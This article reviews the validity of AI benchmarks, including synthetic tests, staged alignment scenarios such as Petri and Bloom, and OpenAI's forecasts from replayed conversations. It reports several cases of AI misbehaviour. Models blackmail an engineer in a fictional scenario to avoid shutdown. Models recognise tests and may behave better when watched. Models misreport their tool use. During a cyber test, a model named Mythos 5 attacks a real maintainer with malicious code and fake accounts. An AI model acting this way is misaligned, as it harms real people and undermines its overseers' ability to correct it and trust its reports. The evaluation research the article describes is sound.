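The result also depends on which model runs the scenario. The peppy model scored about six points higher than the ordinary one when Opus 4.1 ran it, but only about one point higher with GPT-5. In a test of whether models favour themselves when judging, the ranking of four Claude models changed with Bloom's settings. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every setting gives the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, but 0.38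 when they varied how long the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under almost every setting, so that result is more secure than the order of the other three. But the evaluating model was itself a Claude model and was told which model it was testing, so researchers should repeat the test with evaluating models from other companies.

Tests that share a name can also measure different behaviours. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated new safety prompts from records of real AI incidents and compared the resulting ranking of models with their ranking on nine existing safety tests. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was −0.016, so the two rankings put only about half of all pairs of models in the same order, as expected by chance. Seven of the existing tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, while the other two measured whether their output contains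 harmful language. Using only the refusal tests raised the correlation to 0.670, with about 84% of pairs in the same order. An average "safety" score can therefore hide disagreement between the tests it combines.

### When a scenario looks like a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Staged scenarios contain many clues that they are tests. The user may behave strangely, or a chance to misbehave may turn up too conveniently. Anthropic separates clues in the environment, such as inconsistent tool results, from clues in the task itself, such as giving the model unusual authority. Evaluators can remove the environmental clues, but removing the task clues might also remove the temptation they want to test.

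For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenario descriptions to be more realistic and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. Misbehaviour stayed at about the same level for most of the tested models. Awareness of being tested may not have been suppressing much of it. But the new scenarios also made temptations less obvious, and some models missed them. A rise in misbehaviour among models that noticed the temptations could therefore have offset a fall among those that didn't.

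Evaluators can measure a model's awareness of being tested in several ways, and the results differ widely. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in ordinary use and in tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also had monitors check the tested model's written reasoning for statements that this was a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade it.

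| Transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Asking a separate copy of the model whether a transcript comes from a test measures whether the transcript looks like a test, not whether the tested model noticed. The copy often relied on the format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. The tested model's written reasoning is more direct evidence of what affected its behaviour, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

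Awareness of being tested appears to grow with further training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about joint work with OpenAI, reports that it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model in the same training run. OpenAI writes that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. A model can look too safe if it recognises a test of its conduct and behaves better than it would in real use. It can also look too dangerous if it believes its target is simulated and does something it would not do to a real person.

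### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's alternative starts from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tool use. The researchers used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as their forecast for the new model. After its release, they applied the same checks to its real conversations. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026.

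The replayed conversations looked much more like ordinary use than the traditional tests did. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between the predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation makes them look more accurate than they were because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so forecasts can be wrong by a factor of three and still correlate strongly with the outcome.

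A forecaster could also simply assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error was no lower. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There it was more accurate for 8 of 11 kinds, although chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 11% of the time. The evidence is stronger that replaying can predict whether a rate will rise or fall. Across the models, it did so correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by that much, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

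The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They trace most of the error to differences between their replay system and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Their audit would still have discovered this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

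Comparing a forecast with what happens after release directly checks criterion validity, and Petri and Bloom have no such check. However, the same model graded the replies from before and after release. If it fails to detect a certain kind of lie, it will miss it in both sets, and the forecast will still look accurate.

Replaying is harder for agents, because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When they gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and other records, a second model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

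Privacy limits which conversations OpenAI can use. The researchers removed identifying information automatically and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business customers and programs that call the model directly, and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining conversations, and people who opt out may well discuss more sensitive matters.

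Outsiders have no access to these records. Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is useful for a rough comparison, though the test covered only OpenAI models and the conversations came from older ChatGPT models.

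Testing for very rare failures requires staged scenarios even when private data are available. If a model does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations, replaying 1 million of them has only about a 10% chance of turning up even one case.

### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used this scenario and two similar ones to study what a better score means. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated scenarios of the same kind, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and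 with a larger set of such examples it fell to about 1%.

Training on cases like the test cut misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 1%, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Someone who saw only the test result would have concluded that the model had become much safer in general. Practice on paraphrased MuSR questions had a similar effect on reasoning scores. The consequences are worse here, because the developer loses a warning sign while most of the misbehaviour remains.

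Kutasov and colleagues then tried a different kind of training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and also improved the audit results. Two models could therefore have equally low scores on the blackmail test but behave very differently elsewhere. To interpret the score, an evaluator has to know how the developer trained the model, or test the model in situations unlike any in its training data.

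The audits were also staged, so even the better result is not direct evidence about real use. In other research on correcting misbehaviour, Anthropic calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

### Replaying a real attack

An accident in July 2026 gave evaluators a real case to compare with staged ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and the models also had access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 with its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts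 to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated, but the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

If the model attacked only because it believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by returning to the point just before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, software regularly replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real, then let the model continue. A simulator generated all the results, so nothing reached the outside world.

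Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such edits. Yet after about four edits, it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect, but the model still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked even when they said, in answer to direct questions, that doing so would cause harm. A questionnaire alone would therefore have made these models look safer than they were.

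The researchers think Mythos 5 was looking for reasons to carry on. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

These replays can't show how often Mythos 5 would attack in a new task. They started when the model was already about to submit the code, and the edited summary contained conflicting statements about the target. The model may also have suspected that the replay was simulated. But the replays weaken a common excuse for bad results in staged tests, that the model would have behaved well if it had known the people were real.

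Järviniemi and colleagues also used Petri to test eight models on 100 new scenarios based on the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Claude models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

The low figures are hard to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Anthropic may have made the newer models better behaved, or they may have become better at recognising this kind of test, and the researchers say they can't tell which. GPT-6 Astra might have been more careful with a real target, since its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated, but its attacks were outside the scope of its task even in the simulation.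 Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because some models say this in real use too.

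## How the cases compare when checked against outside evidence

Most of the synthetic tests covered so far were checked by comparing their results with those of another benchmark. Staged scenarios have two rows in the table because OpenAI's replays, which start from natural conversations, had a check that Petri and Bloom lack.

| Case | How evaluators make the items | What they keep secret | Outside measure | Agreement | What failed |
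|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | Templates based on old maths problems | Only the GSM-NoOp questions | Another benchmark, GSM1k | Small open models lost more than the strongest models on both | The variants had larger numbers, and 100 originals were too few to confirm most drops |
| BeyondBench | Algorithms build and solve problems | Nothing | Other benchmarks, with easier kinds of task | None that anyone can interpret | Harder tasks could explain the lower scores |
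| CLadder | Templates turn causal graphs into text | Nothing | Another benchmark, CounterBench | OpenAI's models scored near chance on CounterBench | A simple classifier that ignored the graph scored 86.8% |
| YourBench | Language models write questions about documents | Nothing, unless the user's documents are private | Another benchmark, MMLU | 0.96 for eight models' averages, 0.38 across single subjects | Some subjects became harder and others easier |
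| ArxivRoll | A program cuts up passages from recent papers | The items, until testing ends | Users' votes on Chatbot Arena | 0.61 to 0.76 | The reply format probably lowered many scores |
| HELMET | A program hides facts in long texts | Nothing | Other benchmarks, with more realistic tasks | No synthetic task averaged above 0.8 | Most models scored near 100% or zero on the plain needle test |
| τ-bench | People write tasks and a language model plays the customer | Nothing | Recruited people playing the same customers | One agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators | Simulated customers were easier to deal with |
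| Petri and Bloom | Language models stage situations | Nothing in the tools themselves | None from real use | Not measured | Models may recognise a test |
| OpenAI's replays | A new model continues real conversations | The conversations | Real use after release | 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, with most forecasts within a factor of two to five | The replay system differed from the real ChatGPT |

Only the replays were checked against what a model did in real use. ArxivRoll's comparison with Chatbot Arena comes fairly close, since voters there ask their own questions, but a vote records which reply someone preferred, not whether it was right. The τ-bench customers were real people, but they followed a script. GSM-Symbolic, BeyondBench, CLadder, YourBench and HELMET were compared only with other benchmarks, which may share their faults. For example, CLadder's shortcuts also worked on CounterBench.

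### How often benchmarks justify what they measure

Most developers don't even compare their benchmark with a similar one. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published up to 2024, and only 35.2% of the articles included such a comparison. Most articles (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About half of the articles gave some justification for their test, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

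The review makes eight recommendations, and most of them address a problem that came up in one of the cases:

1. **Define what the test measures.** The two sides in the Tower of Hanoi dispute disagreed about whether carrying out a long procedure counts as reasoning.
2. **Measure only that.** ArxivRoll's scores also depend on how a model formats its reply.
3. **Choose items that represent the whole task.** CLadder has too few questions in which comparing two probabilities gives the wrong answer.
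4. **Explain the limits of reused data.** GSM-Symbolic took its templates from a benchmark that developers had been training towards for years.
5. **Prepare for contamination.** ArxivRoll does this by replacing its items.
6. **Use statistics to compare models.** GSM-Symbolic's comparison depended on only 100 original questions.
7. **Analyse the errors.** Reading Gemini's failed needle tests would show whether it had missed the needle or refused to answer.
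8. **Justify the test's validity.** Petri and Bloom still need evidence that their scores predict conduct in real use.

Bean and colleagues also apply the recommendations to GSM8K, which they consider generally valid for grade-school maths. They suggest letting a model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program would calculate. A model that wrote 238 − (71 + 47 + 30) would get credit even if it couldn't add the numbers reliably. If GSM-Symbolic had scored answers this way, its larger numbers would have affected scores much less.

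### Why almost any two tests correlate

Language models differ so much in general ability that a strong model usually beats a weak one on any reasonable test. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared 421 models and found that scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Tests of economically useful work correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as they did with each other.

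*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a scale of general capability and found that its correlation with release date was 0.88 across 757 models, so ranking models by release date alone would give much the same order. The scale also had a correlation of 0.93 with a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, but according to the paper, almost any competent measure would pass such checks.

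This makes ArxivRoll's agreement with Chatbot Arena less impressive. The general scale correlated at 0.70 with rankings from the same site, now called LMArena, across 69 models. The correlations for ArxivRoll's three kinds of question ranged from 0.61 to 0.76. The two studies used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but general ability alone could plausibly produce ArxivRoll's result.

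A more convincing check would test for convergent and discriminant validity, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate, and discriminant validity means that they correlate more weakly with scores on tests of other abilities. If YourBench's new anatomy questions measure knowledge of anatomy in particular, scores on them should predict MMLU's anatomy scores better than its astronomy scores. If they predict both equally well, the questions are probably measuring general ability.

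Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict anything beyond general ability. They gave 23 open models four such benchmarks, a reworked version of each, and eight other tasks that need common sense, such as working out what someone wrongly believes. They adjusted for model size, model family and scores on three tests that have little to do with common sense. They also fitted a prediction formula on five families of models and tested it on the sixth to see whether adding the commonsense benchmark scores improved its predictions.

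The commonsense scores clearly helped predict performance on only two or three of the eight tasks. Tests of social commonsense were not especially good at predicting performance on social tasks, nor were tests of physical commonsense on physical ones. The reworked benchmarks, with flawed items removed or paraphrased, mostly ranked the models as before and predicted performance on the other tasks no better. The eight tasks were themselves small datasets, some with fewer than 100 items, so even a strong result would not have been evidence about real use.

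### The same correlation among similar models

People choosing a model usually compare a few similar ones, but a correlation measured across very different models exaggerates how well a test can separate similar ones. Psychologists call this problem range restriction. For example, a university can compare entrance-exam marks with later grades only for the applicants it admitted. Those applicants all had high marks, so the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all applicants.

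Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula for estimating the correlation in the full group:

ρ = (S/s)r / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the selected group and ρ is the correlation in the full group. The standard deviation of the test scores is s in the selected group and S in the full group. Rearranging the formula, with u = s/S, gives the correlation to expect in a narrower group:

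r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

YourBench's correlation with MMLU was 0.96 across eight very different models. For a group with one fifth of the spread, u is 0.2, so:

r = 0.192 / √(1 − 0.9216 + 0.0369) ≈ 0.57

One test predicts another less well among similar models because the differences between the models are smaller while the noise stays the same. Suppose scores on the second test have a standard deviation of 15 points. With a correlation of 0.96, the part that the first test predicts has a standard deviation of 14.4 points, and the rest has one of 4.2. Among models whose first-test scores are a fifth as spread out, the predictable part falls to 2.9 points while the rest stays at 4.2, so the first test can't predict most of the difference between two models.

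The next table also shows how often the two tests would put a random pair of models in the same order, assuming the scores are normally distributed. By chance, they would agree 50% of the time.

| Spread of the models | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.96 | 91% |
| One half | 0.86 | 83% |
| One fifth | 0.57 | 69% |
| One tenth | 0.32 | 61% |

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter at every level, which may not hold when the best models score close to the maximum. The 0.96 is also uncertain because it comes from only eight models. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.99, which would put the correlation among similar models anywhere from 0.25 to 0.86.

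Range restriction can also make a useful test look worthless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who passed. A needle test that can't rank the six leading models in HELMET might still screen out models that can't handle long texts at all.

Agent benchmarks also have difficulty separating close competitors. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight of them. The scores of neighbouring agents in SWE-bench Verified's top ten differed by less than the errors in its tests. Hu thinks much of the problem comes from reducing each run to a pass or a fail. For example, the top ten agents on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contest tasks, have different contest scores but tie when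 graded only on whether they beat the median human. When Hu reran Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on the quantity that its tests discard. Giving partial credit for such quantities can separate models without new tasks.

Combining many tests can also help. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the estimates are most precise for the strongest models, with a typical standard error less than half that of the weakest fifth, because evaluators test the strongest models on more benchmarks. These estimates were expected to be the least precise, since the strongest models' scores are often close to the maximum.

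### Which decisions need a ranking and which need a level

Two tests agree in ranking if they put models in the same order, and in level if they give each model about the same score. Suppose three models get 90%, 85% and 80% of questions right on a synthetic test about contracts, and 75%, 68% and 60% on a law firm's real contracts. The synthetic test ranks the models correctly but overstates their scores on the real contracts by 15 to 20 points.

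A ranking is enough for the firm to decide which model to try first, or for a developer to choose between two training methods. But the firm needs to know how accurate the model is to decide whether lawyers must check every answer and how long that will take. A model that gets three quarters of the questions right needs checking even if it is the best available. Evaluators also need scores that are comparable across years to measure how much models have improved, so ArxivRoll's changing items make progress hard to track.

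Similar averages don't guarantee similar results on individual tasks either. In the τ-bench study, GPT-4o's average scores with Indian participants and with simulated customers were close only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

### SHELF and two natural collections

*SHELF* (Bommarito, September 2026) tested ranking and level separately. SHELF is a synthetic benchmark for library work, such as sorting documents by subject, and contains 62,899 documents that 25 language models wrote to specification.

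In a real library, subject and style tend to go together, so a model might identify a religious text by its solemn tone. SHELF's generator sets subject, genre, audience and style independently, so it produces odd combinations such as professional sermons about networks and biotechnology. A model that relies on tone alone should do badly on these. The generator can also write new documents after a future model's training has ended, so that model can't have seen them in training.

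Bommarito ranked 24 small models by how well they sorted documents into the 21 main subject classes of the Library of Congress. Each model converts a text into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier learns to predict the subject. Bommarito then repeated the ranking with two natural collections: 3,016 passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and 4,924 English catalogue records from LCSHBench.

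SHELF's ranking correlated at 0.87 with Project Gutenberg's (95% interval 0.61 to 0.98) and at 0.77 with LCSHBench's (0.43 to 0.96). The two natural collections correlated more closely with each other, at 0.96, but the intervals overlap. Bommarito decided that a correlation of at least 0.6 would count as agreement before running three other kinds of subject task, including search. All three met that standard with both collections, but they aren't three independent confirmations because they reuse the same documents and labels.

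The 24 models include some weak ones, so Bommarito also calculated the correlations without the three models least suited to the work. The correlations still met the standard, but the lowest fell from 0.77 to 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. Range restriction, in which a narrower spread of scores lowers a correlation, would produce a fall like this. An early comparison of two SHELF tasks had shown a larger effect of the same kind. The correlation was 0.45 across the first nine models, all of them small, and 0.82 after every model had finished.

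Score levels did not carry over from one collection to another. Bommarito trained a basic word-counting classifier on each collection and tested it on all three. The scores are macro-F1, which averages over the subject classes, runs from 0 to 1, and penalizes both missed documents and wrong labels.

| Trained on | Tested on SHELF | Tested on Gutenberg | Tested on LCSHBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
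| Gutenberg | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| LCSHBench | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

SHELF was by far the easiest collection, but synthetic text does not fully explain the poor transfer. The classifier trained on Gutenberg scored only 0.21 on LCSHBench, although people wrote the texts in both collections.

An experiment with deleted words helps explain why the models' ranking held up better than their score levels. SHELF's documents contain the name of their own subject about three times as often as Gutenberg's do. Deleting such giveaway words lowered the models' average score on SHELF by 3.4 points, while deleting the same number of random words made almost no difference. The order of the models hardly changed (the correlation between before and after was 0.99), because the giveaway words had helped all the models by similar amounts. A shortcut that only some models had learned would change the ranking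 too.

A library could use SHELF to choose which models to try, but it would have to test them on its own catalogue to learn how many records they would get wrong. The agreement covers only subject labels and models with up to 596 million parameters. The two natural collections are also test sets, so SHELF has not been tried in a working library.

### Hardt's case for rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they hold up on new data and absolute scores do not. The best evidence comes from image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark in the 2010s, generally did better on other image datasets too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web images. When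 they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt does not think this stability automatically extends to language models. The ImageNot models all had the same training data, but each language model developer uses a different mixture, so one model may have been trained more for a particular test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the task before testing it. Combining many tasks into one leaderboard is also a problem, because adding weak models can change the order of the top ones.

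Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned each of 61 models on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested them on separate questions. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they put half of all pairs of models in the same order.

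Without the extra training, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With it, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average τ rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

The agreement after fine-tuning seems to reflect something the models already had, rather than fine-tuning making them more alike. Zhang and colleagues ranked the original models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. For base models, this ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For models that developers had trained to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51.

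The result is weaker evidence about how models of similar ability compare. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in their scores, and that factor rose with the amount of computation used in training. Much of the agreement may therefore come from large models outscoring small ones. Agreement with the rankings from other benchmarks also doesn't show that the rankings match performance in real use.

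Generators can supply any amount of training material, which would make it easy to train every model on similar items before comparing them. But if the items contain a shortcut, every model will learn it. Fine-tuning on CLadder's samples brought small and large models to similarly high scores, which gave little basis for ranking the models or judging their causal reasoning.

Many commercial developers make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and newer benchmarks often have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of the method that uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs no training set. This version also made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another maths benchmark, more similar.

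Zhang (2026) explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while training before testing shows which adapts best. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records could use the second ranking. If it plans to use a commercial model unchanged, a lead that comes from extra training still matters, as long as that training helps with the hospital's own work.

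### Failure rates in deployed systems

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model at all needs to know how often it will fail, and a ranking doesn't show that. If one model gives a wrong drug dose in 1% of cases and another in 2%, the first ranks higher, but a hospital might reject both. If the rates were 0.001% and 0.002%, the ranking would be the same, but the hospital might decide differently.

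*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) adds that the size of each error matters as well as the number of errors. Suppose model A makes 200 errors in 10,000 replies to an insurer's customers, and each costs £5 to correct. Model B makes 100 errors, of which 99 also cost £5 each, but the other is a wrongly approved claim that costs £10,000. A's errors cost £1,000 in total and B's cost £10,495, even though B is more accurate.

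An average failure rate can also hide poor results for particular groups, such as GPT-4o's lower success with speakers of African American Vernacular English in the τ-bench study. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that this is one reason systems with strong benchmark scores often turn out to be less useful in practice.

Hardt's position is compatible with this. If absolute scores don't carry over from one dataset to another, a benchmark score is a poor estimate of a failure rate, and a company has to measure that rate in its own work. With a trustworthy ranking, though, it wouldn't have to measure the rate for every model on the market.

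Among the cases here, only OpenAI's study connects test results with failures counted in a deployed system. Replayed conversations predicted well whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, while OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did about as well as a coin toss. A test that focuses on known problems can therefore be a poor guide to whether they are getting worse.

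Similar studies of accuracy would be expensive because someone has to check the replies. Suppose one customer-service model fails on 4% of requests and another on 5%. A company would have to check about 6,700 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing a benchmark's scores with the failure rates of ten such models would require checking about 67,000 replies, and ten models would still give only a rough estimate of the correlation.
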